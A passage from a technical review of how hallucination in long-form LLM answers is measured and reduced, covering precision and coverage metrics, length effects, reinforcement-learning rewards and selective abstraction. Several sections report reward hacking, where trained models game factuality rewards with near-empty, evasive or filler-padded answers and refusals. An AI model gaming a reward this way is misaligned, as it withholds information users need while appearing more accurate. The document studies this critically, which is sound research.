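Counting also weights every omission equally. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that describes her exclusion from the line of succession but not how she returned to it and became queen. Such a biography can be entirely correct, and so have high precision, while leaving out the turning point of her life.

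In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) tested how well existing scores detect missing or false key information. They had a language model answer 6,733 questions and then alter each answer in two ways, once by removing the most important piece of information and once by making it false. When the question is which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the version with the omission discusses his leadership and resistance but doesn't mention the Apache.

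FActScore, a measure of precision, was about the same for the original answers and for those with the key information missing, even though the latter had lost a quarter to a third of their claims, including the most important one. The average number of claims fell from 22.4 to 16.9 on questions with a single answer and from 29.0 to 20.0 on open-ended questions. When the key information was false, FActScore fell by only 5% to 7%.

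Wanner and colleagues propose labelling each claim as vital, okay or less important, and flagging any response in which a vital claim is unsupported or a vital fact is missing. This method would flag the Geronimo answer. But in their test, a language model decides both which information to remove and which claims are vital, so the test partly measures whether those two judgments agree, and neither establishes what a particular reader needed.

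### Scoring against a list of expected facts

Several groups have tried to replace K with an actual list of what a good answer should contain. *VeriFact* objects that K is the same whatever the question, and introduces a benchmark, FactRBench, that supplies reference facts for each prompt. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) measures recall against a set of reference documents, while acknowledging that it is practically impossible to fix a definite list of facts for an open question. (The problem is easier when a supplied document limits what the answer can contain, as in a summary.)

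*MAD-Fact* (2025) builds its list of facts by merging claims from several strong models' answers, giving more weight to claims that more models mention. This is practical and probably captures most of the obvious facts. But a fact that all the models omit won't be on the list, so the score won't reflect the harm from omitting it. If models generally become more cautious about a subject, a list built from their answers will also become shorter.

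Jafari and colleagues instead compile their lists of facts from retrieved documents. On 200 LongFact prompts, GPT-4o-mini had a precision of 38.6% and a recall of 42.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had a precision of 28.6% and a recall of 44.4%. The lists contained 7.4 facts on average, and Jafari and colleagues also report the ratio of claims to listed facts, so we can estimate the counts.

| Model | Claims per answer | Supported | Not supported | Listed facts covered |
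|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38 | 15 | 24 | 3.2 of 7.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60 | 17 | 43 | 3.3 of 7.4 |

Gemini's answers contain about 21 more claims, but only about 2 of those are supported. It has about 15% more supported claims, but its recall against the list of facts is only 4% higher. Measuring recall against a target such as K would have resulted in more credit for the extra material than measuring it against the list.

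The absolute figures are less trustworthy. None of the six models had a precision above 14.1% on biographies, whereas Zhao and colleagues measured more than 90% for GPT-4o on biographies of the same set of people. The models differ, but the gap probably comes mostly from the evidence used to check claims, since Jafari and colleagues count a claim as correct only if their retrieved passages support it. They also conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall, yet three of the six had higher recall than precision on LongFact. Their more useful finding here is that models cover the few most important facts better than the full list, which suggests that moderate cuts tend to remove less important details.

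### Does length itself cause errors?

Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write about the 183 people from FActScore and 140 other topics, such as the Hendra virus, at lengths of about 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words. They checked each claim against Wikipedia and, if it lacked support there, against Google Search. Precision on the biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. On the other topics it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

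These changes are larger when expressed as hallucination rates. Switching from 500-word to 100-word biographies would lower the rate from 9.5% to 5.5%, a 42% cut with no change to the model. If the number of claims is proportional to length, the switch would also remove about four fifths of the correct claims. About 90% of the extra claims in the longer biographies would be right. By the earlier rule for stating doubtful claims, a reader interested in that detail is better off with it unless a wrong claim does more than about 8.5 times as much harm as a right one does good.

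Zhao and colleagues then tested three possible reasons for the decline. One is that early errors lead to later ones, which Min and colleagues had suggested as a partial explanation. To test this, they gave GPT-4o an opening sentence with altered facts, such as a wrong date of birth, and let it write the rest. Precision in the remaining sentences was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% after the original opening. An unsupported claim did make the next claim slightly more likely to be unsupported, but the effect disappeared after that. This is fairly good evidence against errors accumulating, although little else in a biography depends on a date of birth. Confusing two people with the same name might cause more later errors.

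They also tested whether a long text is harder for a model to continue accurately. They asked for a 200-word section on a person's career, preceded by a section of varying length on the person's early or personal life. Precision in the career section stayed between 92.3% and 92.8% regardless of the length of the earlier section.

The remaining explanation is that the model runs out of facts it can state reliably. Zhao and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o write either 400 words on one part of a person's life or 200 words on each of two parts. They combined the results so that both conditions covered the same topics in equal amounts. For early life and career, precision was 86.0% with 400 words on one topic and 88.3% with 200 words on each. Gains for the other pairs of topics were similar, up to 2.9 percentage points.

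So length seems to cause errors mainly by forcing a model to use less certain knowledge. Asking for a shorter text has much the same effect as deleting the doubtful claims from a long one. The experiments cover only GPT-4o, and the researchers couldn't observe its knowledge directly, but the results fit Min and colleagues' finding that models' safest claims come first.

### Instructions to be brief

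Brevity can also make answers less accurate. Giskard, an AI testing company in Paris, runs a multilingual benchmark called Phare. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) used it in *Phare* to test 17 models for hallucination and other faults. *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025) presented the first results, on models from eight laboratories. Part of the test varies a model's instructions, for example by adding "answer this question briefly". According to the news site DIGIT, Giskard found that instructions to be brief made most of the models less reliable and lowered "hallucination resistance" by up to 20%.

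The 20% appears to mean percentage points. Ground News' *More concise chatbot responses tied to increase in hallucinations, study finds* reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 84% to 64% when told to be brief. Its failure rate would have more than doubled, from 16% to 36%. These models are old, and newer ones may respond differently to the same instruction.

This result may not contradict Zhao and colleagues, because the tasks are different. In a biography, the model chooses what to include, so a shorter one can consist of its safest claims. Giskard's effect was strongest for ambiguous or misleading questions, according to AiNews' *Asking AI Chatbots for Short Answers Can Increase Hallucinations*. If someone asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a model can easily supply a reason, but it needs more room to say that the wall isn't visible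 and explain where the idea came from. In such cases, a brief answer becomes a fabrication because it omits the correction.

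## Training for factuality: rewards that shorten answers and rewards that keep the correct claims

Developers can use long-form scores to train models as well as test them. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each prompt, a program gives each answer a score called the reward, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Over thousands of prompts, the model shifts towards whatever gets a high reward. When that includes behavior its developers didn't want, researchers call it reward hacking.

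If the reward is precision alone, the easiest way to increase it is to say very little. Suppose a model is certain of one fact about a person, 90% sure of nine others and 60% sure of twenty more. Stating only the first fact gives an expected precision of 100%, stating the first ten gives 91%, and stating all thirty gives 70%. The one-fact answer gets the highest reward, although the thirty-fact answer would contain 21 correct facts on average.

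Near-empty answers can score well on precision. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with each of five published methods for improving factuality. The model trained with FAITH, a method that uses questions with short answers, averaged only 0.6 claims per response when asked for biographies, 0.4 of them supported. It still had the highest precision of the six models compared, 37.4% against 35.1% for the untrained model. On a set of general factual requests, most of its responses contained no claims at all. Its precision there was 10.1% if those responses counted as zero and 78.1% if they were excluded.

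### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, designed a reward to prevent this. The researchers work at Meta and first released the study in August 2025. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and counted claims with a version of VeriScore that takes under five seconds per answer instead of about two minutes. With G grounded and U ungrounded claims, the reward is:

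reward = G/(G + U + 1) + λ × log(1 + G) + μ × B

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail. The third is meant to keep answers relevant, with B equal to 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to the original model's, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance matter.

The researchers trained versions with different weights and tested them on six sets of prompts. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's. "Light" detail means λ = 0.01 and "heavy" means λ = 0.1.

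| Reward used in training | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, light detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| Precision, relevance, light detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
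| Precision, relevance, heavy detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The main model, trained for precision and relevance, gained 23.1 points of precision. It made 23% more supported claims and about half as many unsupported ones. Shorter answers alone cannot explain this result, because deleting claims never increases the number of supported ones.

The precision-only reward didn't shorten answers either. The researchers warn that optimizing for factuality alone teaches a model to write much less, but in this experiment supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0. The extra 1 in the denominator probably helps explain this, since a single correct claim earns only 1/2 while nine correct claims earn 9/10. Adding a claim raises the expected reward whenever its chance of being right is above the answer's current reward, G/(G + U + 1). A model therefore always raises its expected reward by adding a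 claim it is almost certain of, even if the question didn't call for it.

The win rates suggest that this happened. The precision-only model lost more comparisons than it won. Adding a reward for detail improved both precision and the number of supported claims, but made the answers even less popular. The researchers found that these answers contained more general statements that were true but less relevant. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

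With the heavy detail weight, the model made 88% more supported claims than the original model and its precision was 22 points higher, but GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers more often than not. Compared with the main model, the heavily weighted model added about 15 supported claims and 6 unsupported ones at nearly the same precision. Many readers would choose it based on G and U alone, so these counts can mislead.

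An example in the paper shows both good and bad effects of the training. Asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original model invented a figure for annual emergency visits. The main trained model said only that the emergency department is one of the busiest in the city, but it also gave the hospital's street address, which the original had omitted. It then added the nearly uninformative remark that the hospital's location makes it "easily accessible to a large population".

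The evidence comes entirely from automatic graders, with no human evaluation. The researchers tested with the original VeriScore and a different judge from the one used in training, which reduces the risk that the model merely learned to score well with one grader. But the training and test scores still share a method, so a weakness in how VeriScore counts claims could inflate both.

### An attempt to reproduce the result

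Amatya and colleagues tested this method as one of five. In their first run, precision rose from 35.8% to 36.9% on biographies and from 61.9% to 64.7% on general requests. The number of supported claims fell by about 10% on both, from 12.1 to 10.9 and from 20.0 to 18.1. This looks much more like trading a little coverage for a little precision than like the gains in both that Meta reported. However, the run adjusted a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights, and it had only a tenth of the original training steps, so Amatya and colleagues accept that it doesn't test the method itself. The run also left out the relevance reward, but a second run that included it showed the same pattern.

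They also looked for "filler", meaning supported claims that don't address the prompt, and found it in 36% of the trained model's biographies. The reward rose with the number of filler claims, so a model could exploit it by adding filler. But this short run provides little evidence that the model learned to do so, and the training may not have caused much of the filler. Removing irrelevant claims cut the number of supported claims in biographies by 12% for the untrained model and 11% for the trained one. On general requests, the cuts were 20% and 25%, respectively. The filter that removed these claims was also too aggressive, since human annotators agreed with only 55% of its removals.

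### An all-or-nothing reward and evasive answers

A reward given only when the whole answer is free of errors favors short answers even more strongly. If each claim is 90% likely to be right and errors are independent, a one-claim answer receives the reward 90% of the time, a five-claim answer 59% and a ten-claim answer 35%.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used a reward of this kind, which gave an answer 1 if a checking model found support for every claim and 0 otherwise. They subtracted up to 0.2 each for formatting faults and for giving too little information. They still observed what they call an evasive strategy, in which the model avoids errors by writing overly brief or uninformative answers.

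They report the number of claims per answer and the share that are correct, so we can calculate how many correct and incorrect claims the training removed. The table covers Qwen3-4B, a small open model, trained with a version of the reward that also checks a summary of the model's reasoning.

| Test | Claims per answer | Share correct | Correct claims (calculated) | Incorrect claims (calculated) |
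|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 16.6 → 8.0 | 28.7% → 75.7% | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| LongFact | 22.6 → 14.7 | 89.9% → 97.3% | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| Questions about a supplied document | 8.5 → 4.2 | 83.6% → 93.1% | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |

The same training had very different effects on the three tests. On biographies, where most of the original claims were wrong, the model made about ten fewer incorrect claims per answer and about one more correct claim. On LongFact, where about 90% of the original claims were already correct, it lost roughly three correct claims for every incorrect claim it avoided. The ratio was about the same for questions about a supplied document. The second model trained, MiMo-7B, made fewer correct claims on all three tests.

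The penalty for uninformative answers is too small to stop this. A bare but correct answer loses 0.2 and earns 0.8, while a detailed and correct answer earns 1. A detailed answer with one error earns nothing for accuracy. Expanding a correct answer therefore raises the expected reward only if the chance of adding no errors is above 80%. At 97% confidence per claim, the model can add about seven claims before that chance falls below 80%, and at 90% only two.

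Refusals also inflate the headline result. The share of biographies with no incorrect claims rose from 5.0% to 44.2%, but Wang and colleagues count a refusal with no claims as correct, and the trained model refused about 30% of requests. Refusals could therefore account for up to about 30 percentage points of the final 44.2%.

Wang and colleagues tried two more remedies. One rewarded the model when a judge, instructed to ignore accuracy, found its answer more informative than the original model's. This did not noticeably increase the number of claims. The researchers suspect that the judge kept preferring the shorter answers because the original model's longer ones contained so many errors. If so, accuracy was still affecting the judge's choices despite the instruction.

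The other remedy rewarded the ratio of the new answer's claim count to the original's, capped at 1. The model wrote more claims, mostly late in training, but this version had the lowest accuracy on all three tests. This is unsurprising, because the ratio counts invented claims the same as correct ones. Counting only supported claims would have removed the incentive to invent claims, although Meta's experiment shows that a model may then add irrelevant facts.

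### Binary RAR: fewer than half the claims, nearly as many correct ones

A similar all-or-nothing reward produced a better result in Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. Their method is called Binary RAR, short for retrieval-augmented reward. They prepared it by searching Google for each training prompt and storing up to ten relevant web pages. During training, the reward for each answer takes three steps to compute:

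1. A search program picks the eight stored passages most relevant to the prompt and the answer.
2. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, reads the passages and the whole answer and looks for contradictions.
3. The answer earns 0 if the checker finds a contradiction and 1 if it does not.

The checker doesn't split the answer into claims, which makes the method two to four times faster than a VeriScore reward. Its instructions don't count omissions as errors, and it also passes any claim that the passages neither confirm nor contradict. "I don't know" and answers too vague to contradict therefore receive the full reward.

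A separate penalty, called a KL penalty, discourages the model from moving too far from the original model's behaviour. In one experiment, a penalty weight of 0.001 let the model collect the reward with overly short answers, and a weight of 0.003 prevented this. The right weight seems to depend on the model, because the main Qwen3-8B run used 0.001 without this problem. Wang and colleagues trained with no KL penalty, which may partly explain why their models dropped so many correct claims.

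On biographies, Binary RAR reduced Qwen3-8B's average from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while correct claims went from 8.8 to 8.6. Subtracting gives 21.2 ungrounded claims before training and 5.0 after it. Precision rises from 8.8/30.0, or 29%, to 8.6/13.6, or 63%. (The published hallucination rates, 76.2% and 45.8%, imply somewhat lower precision, probably because the researchers averaged the rates of individual biographies instead of pooling the claims.)

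The biographies had a net loss of 16.4 claims, all but 0.2 of them ungrounded. The formula used earlier to split a fall in incorrect claims into a volume part and a precision part would attribute about 54% of this fall to making fewer claims. That suggests lost coverage, but almost no correct claims were lost, so the count of correct claims is the better guide here.

These averages only count correct claims, so the 8.6 after training may be different claims from the 8.8 before, or less useful ones. The model does replace some claims. In an example about the names of American states, the trained model dropped errors about Connecticut and Rhode Island and added correct examples of states named after royalty. This looks like an improvement, but we can't tell from the averages how typical it is.

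On AlpacaEval, a test of general requests in which a judge model compares answers with those of a reference model, the trained model's answers were shorter but its win rate barely changed, from 59.4% to 59.3%. Adjusted for length, the win rate fell from 54.7% to 53.9%. Part of this stability comes from how the researchers chose the final model, because they stopped training whenever a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any test of general ability.

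For comparison, they trained the same model with VeriScore precision as the reward. The model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 54.7% to 42.2%, and they noticed it adding irrelevant facts and replacing details with broad, trivially true statements. This result is stronger evidence against precision-only rewards than against Meta's full method, because the comparison apparently left out Meta's relevance term.

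A later experiment casts some doubt on how widely the result holds. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained four models with Binary RAR and scored them with F1@K, which combines precision with the number of supported claims. Averaged over five tests, the score improved substantially only for Llama-3.1-8B, from 61.5 to 68.1. It changed from 60.6 to 59.7 for Qwen3-4B, 65.6 to 65.8 for Qwen3-8B and 67.5 to 68.5 for Qwen3-14B. A VeriScore reward gave similar results.

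The biography scores are the most informative. With the original study's counts and K = 26, the value VeriScore's developers used for biographies, the F1@K formula gives Qwen3-8B a score of about 31 before training and 43 after. Luo and colleagues measured 39.9 before and 40.1 after. Their value of K, their checker and perhaps their training setup differed, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable. But removing many ungrounded claims while keeping the number of correct claims steady should raise F1@K for any plausible K, and their score barely changed. Either the training removed fewer ungrounded claims than in the original study or it also removed correct ones.

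### The same reward on short questions

Binary RAR also taught the model to decline to answer short questions. Chen, Asai and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on PopQA, which asks about people and things of varying fame, and on GPQA, which asks multiple-choice science questions. They told the model to answer "I don't know" when unsure, then repeated the tests, asking for a best guess. The shares of questions answered correctly in the first run, and the shares declined before training, are calculated from their other figures.

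| Test | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when told to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Before | 20% | 71.2% | 8% | 20.2% |
| PopQA | After | 18% | 26.8% | 55.2% | 20.6% |
| GPQA | Before | 49% | 50.0% | 1% | 48.2% |
| GPQA | After | 44% | 28.3% | 27.5% | 48.8% |

The reductions in incorrect answers given in the study's summary, 44.4% on PopQA and 21.7% on GPQA, are in percentage points. The relative reductions are 62% and 43%.

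The guessing test shows that the model's knowledge was about the same after training as before. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from declining to answer, as it did for GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. The model lost about one right answer for every 18 wrong ones it avoided on PopQA, and about one for every five on GPQA. Declining loses more right answers on a multiple-choice test like GPQA, where even a poor guess is often right.

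Wang and colleagues saw caution and knowledge change at different times during training. On TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, MiMo-7B's rate of wrong answers dropped steeply before step 40, while its accuracy barely moved. Accuracy rose only after the rate of wrong answers had levelled off. Stopping training early would therefore produce a model that gives far fewer wrong answers but hardly any more right ones.

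### Rewards that put a value on coverage

A reward can give credit for correct content directly instead of relying on a KL penalty or a judge to protect it. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses a simple design that gives one point for each correct claim and subtracts a fixed ε for every claim, right or wrong. Adding a claim with probability p of being right changes the expected reward by p − ε, so stating it raises the expected reward whenever p is above ε. This is the same rule as the SimpleQA penalty for wrong answers, with ε as the confidence threshold. Under a precision reward, the threshold depends on how accurate the rest of the answer is, but here it is fixed. The model can still raise its reward by padding the answer with irrelevant claims that are certain to be correct, since each one adds 1 − ε.

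*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* deals with padding by rewarding particular facts. Before training, its developers collect claims from the original model's answers and keep those they can verify. The trained model is then rewarded for covering the facts on this list. This directly discourages it from dropping things it used to get right, which a reward based only on the number of correct claims can't do. But the list can't include anything the original model didn't mention, and it will keep any trivial facts that the original model tended to include.

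Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed comparison of such rewards in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*. They trained a customer-support agent on past conversations in which human operators answered questions about a referral programme. They split each operator's reply into claims and checked them against the records the agent can read. Of 8,680 factual claims, 74.8% passed. The verified claims serve as a list of what a good answer should contain.

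In the table below, the share flagged is the percentage of the agent's text answers in which a judge found an unsupported claim, a contradiction or a broken rule. The agent doesn't answer every customer, because it may instead ask for clarification or hand the conversation to a human.

| Reward | Answers flagged | Customer's need addressed | Conversations answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 24.8% | 61.8% | 77.6% |
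| Coverage only | 76.7% | 86.8% | 81.2% |
| Both, combined as an F-score | 32.5% | 68.3% | 81.2% |

Rewarding precision alone gave the fewest flagged answers, but the agent answered fewer customers and met their needs least often. Rewarding coverage alone did the reverse, because unsupported additions were not penalized. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in open-ended and medical questions, where rewarding only coverage of a list of criteria made answers longer, with more unnecessary and false content. On HealthBench, these answers beat the original model's in only 22.1% of comparisons. Adding a precision reward raised this to 74.1%.

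Stoianov and colleagues settled on a reward based on p × (0.3 + 0.7c), where p is precision and c is coverage of the verified claims. A fully accurate answer earns 0.3 if it covers none of the verified claims and 1 if it covers all of them. An answer with no accurate claims earns nothing from this term. They also added penalties for specific mistakes that professional reviewers had found. With the complete reward, the agent answered 88.9% of conversations in text, and the judge flagged 8.6% of those answers.

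An earlier version, trained to imitate answers from GPT-5.5, answered only 60.2% of conversations, and 13.6% of those answers were flagged. Flagged answers made up nearly the same share of all conversations for both models, 8.2% for the imitation model and 7.6% for the final one. However, the final model gave an unflagged answer in 81% of conversations, compared with 52% for the imitation model. But it met the customer's need less often, 71.5% of the time compared with 80.4%, so some of its additional answers were apparently accurate but irrelevant.

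In a nine-day live trial, the final model closed 84.4% of conversations without a human operator, compared with 82.2% for the imitation model. Reviewers found critical errors in 0.9% of the final model's conversations and 3.1% of the imitation model's. The final model didn't get its lower error rate by passing more customers to human staff, although a conversation can close without solving the customer's problem.

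### Holding length fixed

Another way to separate fabrication from coverage is to keep answers the same length and see whether errors still fall. *Reliability Scales Inversely* does this without changing any model weights. While a small model writes, a larger model from the same family calculates probabilities for each next token. When the larger model gives a high probability to a token that the small model underrates, the method adjusts the small model's probabilities for the next few tokens. The adjustment suppresses tokens on which the two models disagree unusually strongly in either direction, while keeping their average disagreement the same.

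Each response stopped at 256 tokens, roughly 200 words. A checker with web search then labelled the claims. For each model, the table compares ordinary responses with those from the best setting of the intervention. The ungrounded share covers only text written after the point where the intervention could begin.

| Model | Claims per response | Ungrounded share |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.52 → 8.19 | 37% → 22% |
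| Qwen3-8B | 8.48 → 7.65 | 35% → 13% |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.25 → 8.60 | 22% → 9% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 7.68 → 7.32 | 61% → 39% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.69 → 6.17 | 54% → 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.30 → 7.91 | 46% → 12% |

The number of claims changed by between −9.7% and +4.2%, while the ungrounded share fell by between 35% and 74%, so the models making fewer claims can't explain the drop. Qwen3-8B's claim count fell the most, by about 0.8 per response. Even if all of those claims had been ungrounded, losing them would have lowered its ungrounded share only from 35% to about 27%, assuming the share was similar throughout the response. The share actually fell to 13%, so the model must have replaced many ungrounded claims with grounded ones.

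The control doesn't establish that the new claims are as informative, since vaguer claims are easier to support and are counted the same way. *Reliability Scales Inversely* treats a steady claim count as evidence of steady informativeness, but it doesn't measure how specific, relevant or important the claims are. Nearly all the responses reached the 256-token limit, so we can't tell from these figures whether the intervention made complete answers shorter or longer.

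The size of the effect is uncertain too. The tests used between 20 and 86 responses per model, and the reported setting was chosen after the fact because it worked best. The intervention also needs the larger model to run alongside the smaller one, so the result is an estimate of how much errors could fall under favourable conditions. It doesn't show that the small model could achieve the same reduction alone.

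Meta's study includes a different fixed-length control, which shows how much such a control can miss. Before the reinforcement learning described above, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained a model to prefer the more precise of two answers. Because more precise answers tend to be shorter, they used only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than 10%. The resulting model averaged 25.7 supported claims, up from 23.5 for the original, and its precision rose from 45.0% to 67.8%. But its answers won only 37.8% of comparisons with the original model's.

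## Withholding uncertain claims or making them less specific

Fixing the length of an answer shows how often a model errs at one amount of output, while selective prediction shows this across a range of amounts. The system gives each output a confidence score and answers only when the score is above a threshold. C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and rejected inputs in pattern recognition in 1970, and Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener gave it a modern mathematical treatment in 2010. Raising the threshold lowers the answer rate and, if the scores are informative, the error rate among the answers given. Plotting the error rate against the answer rate at every threshold produces a curve.

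### Curves of error against answer rate

Suppose a model makes 100 claims, 30 of them ungrounded, and then drops the 30 claims it is least confident in. The number of ungrounded claims it removes depends on how well its confidence separates them from grounded ones.

| Confidence | Grounded claims lost | Ungrounded claims removed | Claims left | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 21 | 9 | 49 grounded, 21 ungrounded | 30% |
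| Partly informative | 12 | 18 | 58 grounded, 12 ungrounded | 17% |
| Perfect | 0 | 30 | 70 grounded, 0 ungrounded | 0% |

If a model's confidence is uninformative, dropping its low-confidence claims amounts to deleting claims at random. The model loses about 21 grounded claims and its rate of ungrounded claims stays near 30%, so its curve is flat. A model with perfect confidence removes every ungrounded claim and no grounded ones.

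More caution alone moves a model along its curve of error rate against answer rate. A model with a lower curve makes fewer errors at the same answer rate, so it must either be able to answer more questions correctly or be better at distinguishing its correct answers from its wrong ones.

We can tell caution from improvement by comparing two models at the same answer rate. Suppose an old model answers 90% of questions and gets 20% of those wrong, while a new one answers 70% and gets 12% of those wrong. We raise the old model's confidence threshold until it also answers 70%. If the old model then gets 12% of its answers wrong, the new model is only more cautious, but if the old model gets 17% wrong, the new model is better. Developers usually publish only one answer rate and error rate for each model, which isn't enough for this comparison unless the models' answer rates happen to be similar.

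The area under the curve summarizes performance at all answer rates in one number, and lower is better. In the example above, uninformative confidence gives an area of 0.30. Perfect confidence gives about 0.05, because the error rate is zero until the answer rate passes 70% and then climbs to 30%. But a model with uninformative confidence that is wrong only 5% of the time also has an area of 0.05. A low area can therefore come from accurate answers or from confidence that identifies errors well. The error rate at a 100% answer rate distinguishes the two cases, since it depends only on accuracy.

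### Replacing a doubtful claim with a vaguer one

In a long answer, a system can keep a claim, drop it, or replace it with a vaguer version that is more likely to be true. When Google introduced its chatbot Bard in February 2023, Bard claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but the first such pictures were taken nearly two decades earlier. Goren and colleagues point out that Bard could have said that the telescope has taken pictures of such planets, which is true and still informative.

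Their method, selective abstraction, produced the cautious answer about the Marburg virus described earlier. After writing an answer, the model works through three steps:

1. It splits the answer into claims and scores its confidence in each.
2. For each claim below the threshold, it writes a series of increasingly vague versions, ending with no claim at all, and scores those too.
3. It keeps the most specific version that passes the threshold and combines the results into a new text.

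Goren and colleagues measure the information in a claim by how far it narrows down the possibilities. If N things of the relevant kind exist and n of them fit the claim, its information is 1 − log(n)/log(N). The public database Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England, so "born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28. Replacing "born in London" with "born in England" therefore keeps about 70% of the information, whereas deleting the claim keeps none.

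The measure is rough. A human annotator estimated the same scores for 100 claims without using Wikidata's counts, and only half of these estimates were within 0.05 of the Wikidata-based scores. The measure also reflects how specific a claim is, not how much a reader needs it.

Raising the threshold reduced both the share of unsupported claims and the amount of information in a biography of the film director George Cukor by gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open-weight model from OpenAI. In the full answer, 69.8% of claims were unsupported. This fell to 38.2% at a threshold of 75, with 68% of the information retained, and to 16.7% at 98, with 18% retained. A false birth date of August 4, 1899 became "born in the 1890s", which is correct. In the strictest version, the account of Cukor's death was reduced to "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult."

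The smallest whole numbers that fit these percentages are 30 unsupported claims out of 43 in the full answer and 13 out of 34 at a threshold of 75. On those counts, supported claims rose from 13 to 21 although the model had learned nothing. A rise in G is therefore poor evidence of new knowledge if the answers have also become vaguer.

Making ungrounded claims vague lowers the hallucination rate more than deleting them does, because the vague claims still count in the denominator. If an answer has 70 grounded and 30 ungrounded claims, deleting 15 of the ungrounded ones leaves 15 ungrounded claims out of 85, or 17.6%. Making the same 15 vague enough to be grounded leaves 15 out of 100, or 15%. The reader gets 15 ungrounded claims either way, so the lower rate is an improvement over deletion only to the extent that the vague claims are worth reading.

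### Results against deletion

Goren and colleagues compared selective abstraction with deleting every claim below the threshold. They measured the area under a curve that uses retained information in place of the answer rate. Averaged over five models, abstraction reduced this area by 20.7% on biographies and 13.2% on LongFact compared with deletion.

They also had three copies of GPT-5.6 Sol judge whether the edited or the original answer would be more useful to the person asking. The judges could look up facts but weren't told which answer was edited. The table shows the areas for biographies, multiplied by 100, and the majority verdicts on 20 pairs of answers per model.

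| Model | Area with deletion | Area with abstraction | Edited answer preferred | Tie | Original preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 | 44.6 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.0 | 59.0 | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 47.0 | 40.3 | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 45.9 | 41.1 | 10 | 7 | 3 |

GPT-5.2 had the largest relative reduction in area, 35.6%, yet it is the only model whose original answers the judges preferred. Most of its original claims were right, so editing often removed detail without correcting anything important. Its edited answers won because the editing had removed a serious error and kept the substance. Twenty pairs per model is a small sample, and a single person checked 30 of the 100 verdicts, agreeing with 25. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from the earlier rule for stating doubtful claims.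 Caution helps when a model is often wrong, but thresholds that suit a weak model will make a strong one needlessly vague.

Goren and colleagues found that simply telling models to answer at a level of detail that fit their uncertainty worked less well than selective abstraction. When both methods retained the same amount of information, the error rate with the instruction was about 12 points higher on biographies and 10 points higher on LongFact. In a small test with two models, stating a confidence threshold in the prompt had no consistent effect.

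The method depends on how well the model's confidence scores separate correct claims from incorrect ones, which Goren and colleagues measured separately for gpt-oss-120b. They calculated how often a randomly chosen correct claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where chance is 50%. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number gave 74%, and using the probabilities it assigned to its own words gave 69%. Asking it whether each claim was true or false, and using the probability of "true", gave 35%, worse than chance. The same model can therefore have a good or bad curve, depending on how a developer extracts its confidence.

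In another test, on ten biographies, Goren and colleagues lowered gpt-oss-20b's hallucination rate to nearly the same level in two ways. When the model had little time to reason, 91.8% of its claims were unsupported. Giving it more time lowered this to 80.1%. Applying selective abstraction to the quick answers, at a threshold of 20, lowered it to 80.0% but kept only 62.7% of their information. The slower answers are listed as retaining all of their information because each answer is compared with its own unedited version, and these answers were never edited. They may still have contained less information than the quick answers, so the two sets would have to be compared directly to tell whether more reasoning is the better remedy.

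### Choosing a threshold for a target error rate

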